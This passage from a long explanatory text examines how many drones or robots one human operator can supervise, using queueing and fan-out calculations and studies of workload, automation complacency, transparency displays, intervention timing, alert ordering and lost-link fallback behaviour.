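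The last column also gives the share of proposals that a busy operator would miss under a 30-second veto, 28 percent with four drones and 52 percent with six. These figures understate the problem because they count a veto as usable even if the operator opens the proposal in the 29th second. If deciding takes a full exchange, about two-thirds of proposals take effect before the operator can decide, even with four drones. Testing the veto button with one drone and an idle operator would not reveal this.

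Doubling the 15 seconds allowed for objecting to a drone's choice of bay would reduce the share missed with four drones only from 36 to 28 percent. Handling urgent proposals first would help more, but the operator would then have to interrupt an exchange with another drone and recall its situation later.

### Waiting time and utilization

The engineer Mary Cummings and her colleagues built waiting into the fan-out formula. In 2008, she and Paul Mitchell added the time a vehicle spends in the queue, $W_Q$, and the time it waits because the operator has not noticed that it needs help, $W_{SA}$:

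$$FO = \frac{NT}{IT + W_Q + W_{SA}} + 1$$

With the 26-second queue for four coastline drones, this gives 200 / 66 + 1, or almost exactly four. If the operator also takes 20 seconds on average to notice a problem, the result falls to 3.3. The formula is cautious because it counts a drone's wait as operator time, even though the operator may be helping another drone meanwhile. But it includes the time taken to notice a problem, which the queue calculation leaves out. This delay can arise when a drone malfunctions without detecting the fault and so does not call the operator.

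Cummings and Mitchell simulated an operator supervising several drones. Accounting for the time drones spent waiting for the operator cut the predicted number one person could supervise by up to 67 percent. Operators' loss of situation awareness caused more of the delay than queueing did. The predicted number still fell by 36 percent when the automation acted unless the operator objected, an arrangement that should have kept queues short.

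Cummings and her colleagues also used utilization, the share of time the operator is busy, as a warning sign. In an experiment on redirecting missiles in flight, people performed worse once their utilization passed about 70 percent. That threshold comes from one kind of task and may not apply exactly to others. On the coastline, an operator could supervise four drones without passing it, but five would slightly exceed it. Adding the operator's regular glances at each drone takes utilization past 80 percent with four drones, so even four looks doubtful.

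### Fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones

In *FleetScape* (July 2026), Xu, Garcia and colleagues reported testing fleets sized below, near and above a calculated fan-out. FleetScape is a mixed-reality headset display that shows drones as miniatures moving around a three-dimensional model of the buildings they are inspecting. The operator can watch the whole fleet, edit one drone's route or fly it by hand.

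The researchers timed three kinds of interaction in trial runs to choose the fleet sizes. Launching a recharged drone took about 5 seconds, taking manual control 38 seconds and replanning a route 51 seconds. They combined these times with how often each drone would need each kind of help, and got an average interaction of 24.8 seconds every 263 seconds. Dividing 263 by 24.8 gives a fan-out of 10.6, so they tested 5, 10 and 15 drones.

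Six experienced pilots, five of them licensed, each flew all three simulated fleets, in varying order. Each session lasted seven minutes and covered five buildings with 532 inspection points. The researchers paused each session three times, hid the display and asked questions such as how many drones had stopped, why, and how many more would probably stop within a minute.

| | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
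|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot's time required, from the fan-out estimate | 47% | 94% | 142% |
| Awareness of the drones' status, from 0 to 1 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of mission progress, from 0 to 1 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Workload rating, out of 10 | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

The pilots' awareness of individual drones fell sharply as the fleet grew from five to ten, before it reached its calculated fan-out. They lost track of which drones were in trouble but kept a fair idea of how the mission was going. Ten drones covered nearly twice as many points as five, so a manager who looked only at productivity would have seen no reason to stop at five.

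Productivity per drone fell with 15 drones, but this may have been due more to a shortage of points to cover than to overloaded pilots. At the ten-drone fleet's rate per drone, 15 drones would have covered 573 points, but there were only 532. Olsen and Goodrich call this task saturation, meaning that the work runs out before the operator reaches capacity.

With six pilots, the difference in awareness between 10 and 15 drones is too small to interpret. The drop from 5 to 10 is larger, but the questions may also have become harder, since bigger fleets had more GPS failures to keep track of. Xu and colleagues call 10.6 an upper bound because real flights would bring radio delays and more serious consequences. They consider 5 to 10 drones the practical range. One licensed pilot was more cautious, saying "five will be comfortable, 10 will be pushing it".

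The pilots also supervised differently as the fleet grew. One pilot rearranged routes to finish the smaller buildings first when supervising five drones, but with 15 gave up on improving the plan and concentrated on keeping the drones safe. Another pilot thought manual control no longer made sense with so many drones. The pilots still had the same controls for each drone but were less willing to use them.

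### One hundred robots

*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes from a field study that one person can supervise such a swarm. The study took place in November 2021 at Fort Campbell, a US Army base, during the last exercise of a DARPA programme on robot swarms in cities. One commander at a time, wearing a virtual-reality headset, sent small drones and ground robots through a mock town to find and secure targets.

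This is consistent with the lower fan-out figures because the commander was doing a different job. If each of 100 robots needed its own 40-second exchange, each would have to work alone for 66 minutes between exchanges, but the drones' batteries lasted only 10 to 20 minutes. Instead, the commander launched plans prepared before the mission and gave orders such as "surveil this building". Software chose the vehicles, and each vehicle planned its own path. A blocked vehicle tried to free itself before the commander intervened.

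The researchers estimated the commander's workload every five seconds from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and background noise. Of 12,181 usable estimates over 12 shifts, 377 (about 3 percent) crossed the threshold for overload. Overload occurred in eight of the shifts and was sometimes concentrated in short periods. On the day important visitors came to watch, the commander had 91 real vehicles ready and was under pressure to keep them moving, and 16 percent of the estimates in the first 35 minutes were in overload. With 30 simulated vehicles added later, that commander deployed 103 different vehicles, a total for the whole shift rather than the number supervised at once.

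The longest overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds and came on another day when the radio network kept failing. The commander was then trying to give orders to just 30 simulated vehicles. A staffing ratio based on the number of vehicles would not have predicted this overload, because the workload came from finding out what had broken.

The 3 percent figure is uncertain for several reasons. Both commanders had helped develop the system and had worked on it for about four years. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so for visual workload the researchers used an average from a model of one person supervising one large drone. Their method therefore could not detect when a commander had too much to look at, which is the most obvious risk with 100 vehicles. On the other hand, stress seems to have raised the estimates of physical workload, so some of the recorded overload may not have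 been real.

The commander also had help from people who watched for safety hazards in the field, changed batteries, ran the software that relayed orders, and sometimes told the commander what to do next. The targets carried printed tags that a simple camera could read, so nobody had to decide whether a blurred shape was a person. Adams and colleagues expect that less reliable recognition, or even a few live video feeds, would raise the workload.

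The study shows that one trained person can direct a swarm of this size through a mission, but it is much weaker evidence that one person can oversee each vehicle. One commander recalled that the team was "flying blind," still giving orders while position reports arrived at least half a minute late.

### Pilots, controllers and fighter jets

Companies that want to fly aircraft among airliners are testing far fewer aircraft per supervisor. *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft* (Ryan, 2026) describes a simulation that NASA and the aircraft developer Wisk completed by July 2026. One supervisor on the ground oversaw three aircraft on fixed routes near San Francisco and spoke directly to air traffic controllers. The controllers used their existing procedures to handle the flights alongside conventional traffic. The scenarios included both routine flights and emergencies.

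The researchers measured how quickly supervisors answered the controllers, how long tasks were delayed, and the supervisors' awareness and workload. These are the right things to measure, because a controller who tells an aircraft to turn needs an answer within seconds and may call a second aircraft while the supervisor is still dealing with the first. Even the seven-second average wait with two coastline drones could be awkward here. The July announcement gave no results, so the simulation is not yet evidence that one person can handle three aircraft.

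Fighter pilots who command accompanying drones have less attention for them because they also have to fly and fight. If flying takes half of a pilot's attention, a fan-out of six falls to three, before accounting for queues. The US Air Force plans to field such drones, which it calls Collaborative Combat Aircraft, around the end of the decade. Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, notes that past proposals ranged from three to eight drones per fighter, and that it is unclear how many the Air Force now expects one person to manage.

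On 1 December 2026, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition official, warned a conference that "we risk drowning people in the data once we get it all connected". His warning is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it comes from the organisation buying the drones, which has good reason to want high ratios of drones to pilots to work. Cropsey wants the drones to be like a phone, complex inside but simple to use. However, a simple display has to leave out most of the data, so software selects what a pilot sees when making lethal decisions.

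### Raising the number

One person who divides an hour equally among 100 vehicles has 36 seconds for each. A designer who wants to add vehicles can help the supervisor do more in that time, make most vehicles able to run without attention, or add supervisors.

Group commands make the largest difference. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) describes another system from the Fort Campbell exercise, with which one user controlled 174 vehicles, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. According to the paper, an operator's effort grows in proportion to the number of robots when each works independently, and faster when the operator has to coordinate them by hand. A group command avoids much of this effort because ordering ten drones to sweep a bay takes about as long as ordering one.

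An operator who commands a group no longer chooses each vehicle and may not know which one will respond. This became a problem at Fort Campbell when the software began mixing real and simulated vehicles. The commander had to pick out the simulated ones individually, knowing that a mistake could endanger people in the launch area, and felt "red lined". Group commands no longer saved effort once it mattered which vehicle moved. On the coastline, a group command could start the search, but it could not help the operator determine whether the orange shape one drone had found was the kayaker.

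Reducing the number of requests also increases fan-out in theory. If the coastline drones could work alone for 400 seconds instead of 200, fan-out would rise from six to 11. But a drone flying at 15 metres per second covers six kilometres in 400 seconds, and the operator may not look at it once during that time.

The benefit of automation also depends on which requests it removes. In the FleetScape estimate, launching recharged drones accounts for half of all interactions, but automating every launch would raise the fan-out only from 10.6 to about 11.8, because each launch takes just five seconds. The average length of the remaining interactions would rise from 25 to about 45 seconds, so a drone that needed help during one of them would usually wait longer. Removing the difficult requests would save far more time, but the organisation most wants a human to handle those.

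Shortening each exchange weakens oversight less, provided the operator still understands the problem. If a better display cut the coastline exchanges from 40 seconds to 25, six drones would keep the operator busy 61 percent of the time and wait 21 seconds on average, slightly less than four drones wait now. The most likely saving is in the time the operator spends recalling what the drone was doing. Cutting the time for judgement would improve the calculated figures just as much but lead to worse decisions.

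Some operators can also keep requests from coinciding. Ukrainian pilots who supervise up to five bombers know roughly when each will reach its target, so they could stagger the launches. The coastline operator can stagger battery changes but can't control when sightings occur.

A second operator reduces waiting sharply. If two people each take three of the six coastline drones, the average wait falls from 57 seconds to 15. If they share all six and whoever is free takes the next call, it falls to six seconds, but the person who answers may not know anything about what that drone has done in the last hour. If catching up adds ten seconds to every exchange, the average time from call to answer is 60 seconds, compared with 55 when each operator keeps the same three drones.

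On their last shift, the Fort Campbell commanders tried working together and divided the town between them. The commander whose workload was recorded never crossed the overload threshold and found the work easier. The other felt busier, because they had to talk more and because it was hard to tell whose order had caused something near the boundary. Neither could see the other's orders until they were sent. The evidence is weak because it comes from one shift with equipment failures, but a clear boundary and a view of each other's pending orders seem worth providing.

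An operator who falls behind might also hand over part of the fleet during the mission. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) studied how changes in the number of drones affect operators. In two online studies, 34 people watched seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones, named the colour of one that vanished and rated their workload. People tended to report more workload after a small cut in the number of drones than when the number had stayed the same, but this difference faded after larger cuts. Increases of eight or more drones made people less accurate.

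The differences were modest, and nobody in the studies commanded a drone. Still, an overloaded operator who gives up one or two drones may not feel relief at once, and a colleague who suddenly receives eight may miss something. Hunt and colleagues suggest adding drones a few at a time and taking them away in larger groups. The second operator needs time to take drones on gradually, so a team can follow this advice only if the first operator asks for help before the queue has built up.

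## Keeping the operator able to notice a problem and take over

Long stretches of successful automation make operators slower to notice a problem, less sure what it means and clumsier at fixing it. They keep the right to intervene, but their interventions become less likely to work. An operator with only two drones has plenty of time for each, yet may be badly placed to take control of either one after both have searched without trouble for three hours.

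### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how automating an industrial plant can add to the operators' problems instead of removing them. A designer who considers operators unreliable automates as much of their work as possible. The operators still have to do the tasks the designer couldn't automate, and they must also monitor the automated ones.

Noticing a problem and taking over are both harder than they look, partly because operators lose skills and knowledge they don't use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with a few smooth actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. A former expert who has spent months monitoring may handle the controls like a beginner. People also recall best the knowledge they use often. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on staff who had once run them by hand,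 and that later generations would not have those skills. The same concern applies to a drone coordinator who has never flown manually.

Even a highly motivated person, she wrote, cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Also, if an organisation installed a computer because it makes better decisions than people, the person checking it can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable.

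As drones become more reliable, operators get less practice at taking over. Suppose a drone needs a manual takeover once in 500 flying hours, and an operator supervises four drones for 20 hours a week. The operator takes over about once every six weeks. If engineers make the drones ten times more reliable, the operator takes over about once every 14 months. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, because its operators so rarely take over.

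### Out of the loop

In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested how people perform when automation fails. They gave people a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored knowledge to a decision, and varied how much control people kept. When the expert system failed, those who had kept less control had lower situation awareness, meaning they were worse at perceiving what was happening, understanding it and anticipating what would come next. They also took longer to decide without the system.

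Workload ratings did not vary with the level of automation, so overwork is an unlikely explanation. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. Someone who chooses a route has to work out what the information means, but someone who watches a computer choose can see the same information without interpreting it.

Complacency is a related problem, in which people check automation too rarely because it has worked well. In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh asked people to do several tasks at once while an automated system monitored for faults. They missed more of the system's failures when its reliability was constant than when it varied.

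Checking an automated system less often, which is often called complacency, can be a sensible use of an operator's time. If a five-second glance at a coastline drone reveals an error once in 500 glances, the operator spends about 42 minutes to find each error, while requests from other drones go unanswered. Telling the operator to be more vigilant does not change this. Adding artificial failures might keep operators alert, but Bainbridge warned that they would then stop trusting the system.

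### Automation that helps until it fails

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 experiments in which people worked with different degrees of automation. At higher degrees, the software did more of the work at one stage of a task or took over a later stage, such as choosing an action as well as analysing the information. They calculated a rank correlation for each experiment, on a scale where 1 means a measure always rises with the degree of automation and −1 means it always falls.

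| Measure | Average correlation with the degree of automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | +0.51 |
| Workload as people rated it | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 |
| Manual performance after the automation failed | −0.34 |

More automation was associated with better performance and somewhat less work when the system functioned, but with worse performance after it failed. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. The pattern was much stronger in experiments where the software went from analysing information to choosing an action, with a correlation of −0.90 between the degree of automation and performance after a failure. The researchers therefore recommended keeping people involved in choosing actions wherever manual takeover matters.

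The recommendation is sensible, but −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks, because apparently only two of those experiments measured manual performance after a failure. Individual results also varied widely. In Endsley and David Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), both situation awareness and workload tended to rise with automation.

The main criticism of the laboratory studies is that most participants were students doing simplified tasks. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested licensed nuclear operators in a full simulator of their control room. With more automation, the operators' situation awareness rose, their workload did not fall as expected, and their performance after a failure did not get worse. In an earlier exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning had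 argued that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so laboratory data cannot predict how people will perform in complex systems.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, reply that the automation in the nuclear study, software that guided crews through procedures, never failed. A valve in the plant failed, and working software might well help a crew deal with that. They also object that, for the awareness measure, operators reported which readings were important, not what the readings were, and that the crews' own ratings suggested they felt more out of the loop. They concede that their 18 experiments included few professionals in realistic settings, and they consider the question open.

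Whether more automation helps the operator of an unmanned vehicle largely depends on what fails. If a coastline drone damages a propeller and its software is working, more automation will probably help. If the software miscalculates the drone's position, the operator has to doubt the system that has been supplying the information. The lumberjack effect concerns this second kind of failure, which the Watchkeeper crews also experienced. Designers should therefore plan for each kind separately.

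### What slows a takeover

To take over, an operator has to notice that something is wrong, understand it, decide what to do and act. Noticing takes longest when the automation hides the fault. Bainbridge warned that a controller can hide a failure by correcting for it, until the correction is no longer enough. An autopilot may keep raising the power to a failing motor, so the drone flies level until the motor stops. She wanted automatic systems to fail obviously and to monitor unusual changes, so the drone should report the extra power while it is still flying level.

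Operators need time to build up a picture of the situation. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Remote operators also miss physical cues. *What factors may influence decision-making* (2022), a review of research relevant to uncrewed ships, notes that remote pilots cannot feel a change in engine vibration and that operators ashore lose a navigator's sense of the ship's movement.

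Software that offers advice can slow the decision. Bainbridge cites a study in which computer assistance made performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and then also had to check the computer's answer. An aid can also draw the operator's attention away from the vehicle. The ship review describes an airliner that struck a seawall at Boston's Logan airport in 1973 while its crew tried to interpret their flight director, an automated steering aid, instead of watching their altitude, heading and speed.

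Operators who are out of practice act slowly because they have to wait and see what each movement does. They also may not be able to tell whether the vehicle is faulty or their last correction was too large. Radio delay makes both problems worse.

The next table applies assumed times to the earlier example of a drone heading for a crowded beach at 15 metres per second.

| Step | Operator already watching this drone | Operator busy with another drone |
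|---|---|---|
| Notice | 3 s | 20 s |
| Understand | 5 s | 20 s |
| Decide | 4 s | 8 s |
| Act, including the link and the drone's response | 3 s | 6 s |
| Total | 15 s | 54 s |
| Distance flown | 225 m | 810 m |

If the beach is 300 metres away, only the operator who is already watching can stop the drone in time. An alarm that interrupts the other exchange might cut the time the busy operator takes to notice a problem from 20 seconds to two. The drone would still fly 540 metres, because the operator would then have to work out what was wrong.

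How quickly a failure develops should determine whether a person or an automatic system responds. Bainbridge thought people could handle a shutdown if the process could be left for several minutes while they worked out what was happening. For somewhat faster failures, a thoroughly rehearsed response might gain time. Failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she wrote, nobody should build the system. A quadcopter can often stop and hover, which gives the operator minutes instead of seconds to respond.

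Newer software may leave operators less time to notice a problem and take over. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, argue that when AI agents choose their own tools and pass work to one another, activity speeds up, failures have consequences sooner, and the operator's understanding of the system goes out of date. They conclude that an operator's presence alone does not establish human oversight. They base this argument on how such systems are built and did not test how well people supervise them.

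### Showing plans, reasons and expected outcomes

A good interface can shorten the middle stage of a takeover by showing what the machine is doing and why. *Humans and Autonomy* (Barnes, Chen and Hill, 2017) describes the US Army Research Laboratory's model of transparency, which has three levels. The last column of the table applies these levels to the coastline search.

| Level | What the operator can see | Example |
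|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current actions and plan | Drone 3 is leaving the north bay for the harbour mouth |
| 2 | The reasoning | The tide has turned and may have carried the kayak that way |
| 3 | Expected outcome, with its uncertainty | The search will take 12 minutes; the drift estimate may be wrong by 400 metres |

Mercado and colleagues tested these levels in 2016 on a simulated base defence with unmanned aircraft, boats and ground vehicles. In each of 24 scenarios, a planning agent offered two plans and marked the one it preferred. Participants saw eight scenarios with only the first level of information, eight with the first two and eight with all three. Messages during the scenarios supported the agent's preferred plan 63 percent of the time, so a participant who always accepted it would have been right that often.

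When participants could see the reasoning, they accepted the preferred plan less often when it was wrong and rejected it less often when it was right. They had more to read, but their workload and response time did not increase. Their trust was higher when they also saw expected outcomes. Barnes and colleagues do not report how many people participated or how large these improvements were.

In a second experiment, Stowers and colleagues separated uncertainty from the predicted outcomes. Adding uncertainty improved operators' decisions overall, most clearly by helping them reject the agent's plan when the alternative was better. Unlike the first experiment, this one found no significant increase in trust. This is not necessarily a flaw in the display, because operators should sometimes trust an estimate less when they learn that it is uncertain.

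Giving operators more information did not always help. In experiments with a small robot that accompanied an infantry squad, showing the robot's reasoning raised trust, and in a later test, showing its predictions improved both trust and situation awareness. Showing its uncertainty brought no benefit in either test. In a simulated convoy, short text explanations made operators less likely to accept bad route suggestions, but unnecessary detail lowered performance. These operators were supervising three vehicles while watching for threats on all sides of their own, so they had little attention left for reading.

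These experiments are good evidence that explanations help people judge a proposal, but weaker evidence about takeovers. Participants chose between two plans and did not have to rescue a vehicle that was already going wrong. The base-defence agent was also wrong in more than a third of cases, which gave them good reason to read its explanations. If an agent is wrong only once in a hundred times, operators may stop reading its explanations, however clear.

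### Ships that need a human after hours of calm

Operators who supervise ships remotely have long quiet periods and occasionally need to take over urgently. According to the 2022 review, they may become bored and passive when a ship is in open water and nothing is wrong, and then need time to understand the situation again in an emergency. Ships are slower than aircraft, so operators may have more time to decide, but ships also take longer to stop.

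One proposal in the review is to have operators actively monitor the ship's performance, engine and communications, as well as the weather. Bainbridge's warning about logs applies here, since copying the engine temperature every 20 minutes probably wouldn't keep an operator in the loop. Asking the operator to predict when the ship will reach its next turn, and then showing how far off the prediction was, would at least require some thought.

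In *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025) cover 100 studies of autonomous and remotely operated ships and find that unsafe human actions are concentrated in handovers and emergencies. For remote supervision, they distinguish a backup operator, who follows the ship's navigation and decides whether to take over, from a passive operator, who waits until the system asks for help. The passive operator starts a takeover knowing almost nothing about the situation, a difference that would not show up in a staffing plan that counted only the number of people on duty.

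Zhang and colleagues propose a display that estimates the operator's mental state and adjusts what it explains and when. This might spare a busy operator some reading. But Bainbridge considered a similar idea in 1983 and noted that nobody knew how confusing people would find display changes they had not made themselves. An interface that rearranges itself during an emergency could slow the takeover. It seems safer to keep the main information in a fixed place and let the software adjust only the extra detail.

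Much of the maritime advice still relies on analogy. The 2022 review had no known accident involving an autonomous ship to study, so it applied its findings to a drone accident. It concluded that alerts need careful design and that operators need training for emergencies as well as normal work. These lessons are reasonable, but they do not show how quickly a person ashore can take over a ship.

### Stepping in too early or too often

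Operators who are alert and able to take over can still do harm by intervening when the machine would have managed. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, studied this with a simulated tracked robot exploring tunnels. In each of four missions, 27 people watched the robot and could intervene once, when they thought it was in difficulty, by placing a waypoint, a point on the map for the robot to drive to. Everyone saw the same recorded run until they intervened. The researchers then ran the simulation forward to measure how much of the tunnel the robot explored.

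The 11 novices stepped in earliest, usually because the robot had stopped or come close to a wall. The 11 people with intermediate experience and the five experts waited until the robot was closer to being stuck. One expert said of a mission that the robot would probably have recovered by itself if the operator had been more patient.

On average, robots explored more area with help from experts or intermediates than when left alone. Novices' help made no significant difference, and some of their interventions reduced the area explored. This was partly because of where they sent the robot. In one mission, novices and intermediates directed it into a narrow tunnel without recognising the danger, whereas experts generally turned it away from places where it could fail. Yet novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, about the same as the experts' 6.8 and well above the intermediates' 4.2.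 Only 19 people answered that question, but an organisation should be careful about using confidence to decide who is ready to supervise alone.

In one mission, the robot did better alone than with human help. It met no serious trouble until near the end, when it chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a short new one, and few participants corrected that mistake. The experiment's rules probably exaggerated the harm from human help, because anyone who intervened early could not do so again. The five experts are also a very small group, and the analysis appears to treat each person's four missions as independent results, which makes the differences look more certain than they are.

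Most participants, especially novices, preferred the robot to ask for help, while experienced people were more willing to step in unprompted. A designer could therefore give new operators more prompts and let experts reduce the number. But the robot must still recognise when it needs help, and in that late mission it chose the wrong tunnel without being stuck.

Mary Cummings, Andrew Clare and Christin Hart found a similar problem in 2010 when operators supervised a simulated team of unmanned vehicles that divided tasks among themselves. Software prompted the operators to consider new plans at one of three rates. Frequent replanning raised workload and lowered the whole system's performance. Operators who ignored the prompts and made rapid changes of their own also did worse. Every new plan took attention to assess, and it could redirect vehicles already on their way to useful work.

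Workload may make this habit worse. Bainbridge quotes an older observation that people let a computer assign most of the work when their workload was light but overrode it much more often when they were busy. An overloaded coastline operator might therefore start redirecting drones just when new orders are hardest to check. Showing the operator an order's drawbacks before it takes effect, as with the second pass on a low battery, would help too.

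### Alerts, intentions, practice and handovers

Alerts should appear in order of the time left to deal with them. The operator must finish giving a command early enough to allow for delays in the link and the vehicle's response, so the designer has to subtract those delays when calculating the time left. For example, if three coastline drones raise alerts almost together and each alert takes 40 seconds to handle, an operator who handles them one at a time needs two minutes to deal with all three.

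| Alert, in order of arrival | Time left | Finished in order of arrival | Finished in order of time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone 1 needs a different landing place | 180 s | 40 s | 120 s |
| Drone 2 is about to lose sight of a possible swimmer | 95 s | 80 s | 80 s |
| Drone 3 is drifting into a rescue helicopter's airspace | 45 s | 120 s, too late | 40 s |

Ranking the alerts by time left saves all three. If drone 3 had only 15 seconds left, it should move away by itself and report afterwards, since a 40-second exchange would take too long. This ranking works badly when the operator can't handle every alert, because a trivial one that is about to expire may come before a serious one. The designer should therefore keep alerts that can lapse harmlessly out of the queue, and rank the rest by harm when there isn't time for all of them.

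The display should also show each vehicle's next planned action, when it will happen and what would change that plan. It needs to include the facts the software is acting on, such as whether it has registered a landing. A short line is usually enough, with the reasons available at one touch. Bainbridge advised against making operators switch between displays to gather the information for one decision, and this matters even more when the drone keeps moving while they look.

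Operators need regular practice at manual control. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator training where that is impractical. On the coastline, an operator could fly one drone by hand during the transit to the search area while a colleague watches the others. A simple simulator can teach how a drone generally behaves, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast reactions. Trainers cannot rehearse faults that nobody has imagined, so they should also teach general methods, such as gaining height, stopping the vehicle and checking one instrument against another.

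Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, warn against skimping on this training. Boeing insisted that pilots moving from earlier 737s to the 737 MAX needed none, and pilots were not told about new software that could push the nose down. That software became central to two fatal crashes. Hollnagel and Dekker argue more broadly that designers should stop treating people's variability as a defect, because systems often keep working only when people depart from a plan that does not fit. For drone crews, this means practising problems that the reference card does not cover or answers wrongly.

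When a vehicle hands over control, its message should cover what is wrong, what the vehicle has already tried, how long the operator has and what will happen if nobody answers. "Navigation error" leaves the operator to work all of this out. "Drone 3 has lost its satellite position and is hovering at 60 metres; battery for six minutes; will land on the beach below unless redirected" lets the operator start deciding at once and see that people on the beach may be in the way. The drone should hover until the operator accepts control, as it should after an automatic recovery.

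An operator taking over from another operator needs the same details. Whoever takes over the coastline search at noon should spend some time beside the outgoing operator, following the drones and asking which have had problems, such as using more battery than the others. If the shifts do not overlap, the new operator will have to learn this from the drones' requests, 40 seconds at a time.

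## Planning for the times when nobody can watch

Even a rested and well-informed operator needs a working link to the vehicle. The link can fail unexpectedly, and sometimes the designer knows before launch that the vehicle will be out of contact for minutes or days. In either case, somebody has to decide in advance what the vehicle may do while it cannot receive orders.

### Why contact breaks

Terrain is the most common cause of lost contact. A drone flying along a coastline may lose contact behind a headland because its radio needs a fairly clear path to the control station. The operator can often predict this from a map, and the drone can often restore contact by climbing.

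Jamming is harder to predict. A jammer drowns out the wanted signal at the receiver, so it affects the nearest receiver most. A drone close to the jammer may stop receiving commands while the operator, several kilometres away, still receives its video. The operator can then see a mistake happen but cannot correct it. Jammers may also block satellite navigation, which leaves the drone without a reliable position fix as well as unsupervised.

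Military crews sometimes choose radio silence because an enemy can locate a vehicle or its control station from their transmissions. A crew that expects to hear nothing for three hours can't treat silence as a sign of trouble, so it needs to decide beforehand when and where the vehicle should reappear.

Underwater vehicles mostly have to communicate by sound, which travels through water at about 1,500 metres a second. If a vehicle 3 kilometres from its ship reports an obstacle, the report takes two seconds to arrive and an order takes two more to return. Even if the operator answers instantly, a vehicle moving at 2 metres a second travels 8 metres in that time. Low bandwidth is often the bigger problem. At 5,000 bits a second, a one-megabyte photograph takes almost 27 minutes to send, so the operator has to judge the situation from a few numbers and a coarse picture.

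### Hold, return, land or continue

Fallback behaviour is what a vehicle does by itself when the link, a sensor or the operator fails. Designers usually choose among four responses to a lost link.

| Fallback | Where it suits | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hold position | Short outages, if the vehicle can hover or circle safely | The battery drains, and waiting beside a jammer does not restore the link |
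| Return | Long outages with a clear route home | The route crosses a cliff or a crowd, or leads an enemy to the launch site |
| Land, or surface if under water | Low battery or a failing motor | There are people, deep water or ice in the way |
| Continue within limits | Planned silence, or a mission worth more than the vehicle | The situation changes and nobody can call the vehicle off |

The choice depends partly on how long outages last. Suppose nine in ten outages on the coast end within 20 seconds. A drone that turns for home after five seconds will keep abandoning its search for nothing, whereas one that waits 20 seconds will ride out most of them. The battery limits how long it can go on waiting:

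$$t_{hold} \leq t_{battery} - t_{return} - t_{reserve}$$

A drone with 12 minutes of battery, a five-minute flight home and a two-minute reserve can hold for five minutes before it must turn back. The flight home covers 4.5 kilometres at 15 metres a second. A headwind of 5 metres a second lengthens the flight to seven and a half minutes and cuts the longest safe hold to two and a half. In that wind, a drone that held for a fixed five minutes would use up its reserve and come down 300 metres short of home. The drone should therefore recalculate its hold limit from the wind it measures.

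A good fallback is often a sequence of actions. The coastline drone might finish its current leg, climb to look for a signal, hover until it reaches its battery limit and then fly home over water. If it is keeping a possible swimmer in view, it should probably skip the climb.

Fallbacks that work for one vehicle can be dangerous for several. Jamming may cut off all six coastline drones at once, and if they all fly home at the same height to the same landing spot, they may collide. Giving each drone its own altitude and arrival time avoids this. When the link returns, all six may contact the operator at once. If each exchange takes 40 seconds, the last drone will wait 200 seconds for its turn. Each drone should therefore continue its fallback until the operator resumes control. It should also discard old orders, since an instruction to descend may be dangerous if it arrives a minute late.

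A vehicle that continues within limits needs something on board to enforce them. *GURU* describes an established pattern, the Simplex architecture, in which capable but unverified software controls the vehicle until it nears the edge of its safe range. A simpler, verified controller then takes over. On the coastline, the search software could choose the route freely until the drone came within 50 metres of a crowded beach. The simpler controller would then turn it away.

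The 50-metre margin has to cover both the turn and any error in position. If the drone is flying at 15 metres a second and takes two seconds to react and turn, it uses 30 metres, which leaves 20 for navigation error. Under jamming, the error could easily be 100 metres. The backup controller would then turn the drone in the wrong place, even if engineers had verified the controller thoroughly. A designer who expects the drone to lose satellite navigation needs either a much wider margin or a second way to find the boundary, such as a camera that recognises the shoreline.

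### HUGIN with its ship and without it

The underwater vehicle HUGIN can work under close supervision or entirely alone. The Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI) developed it with the manufacturer Kongsberg. It is 5 to 7 metres long, dives to 6,000 metres and runs for one to three days on its battery, according to FFI's *The story of Hugin*.

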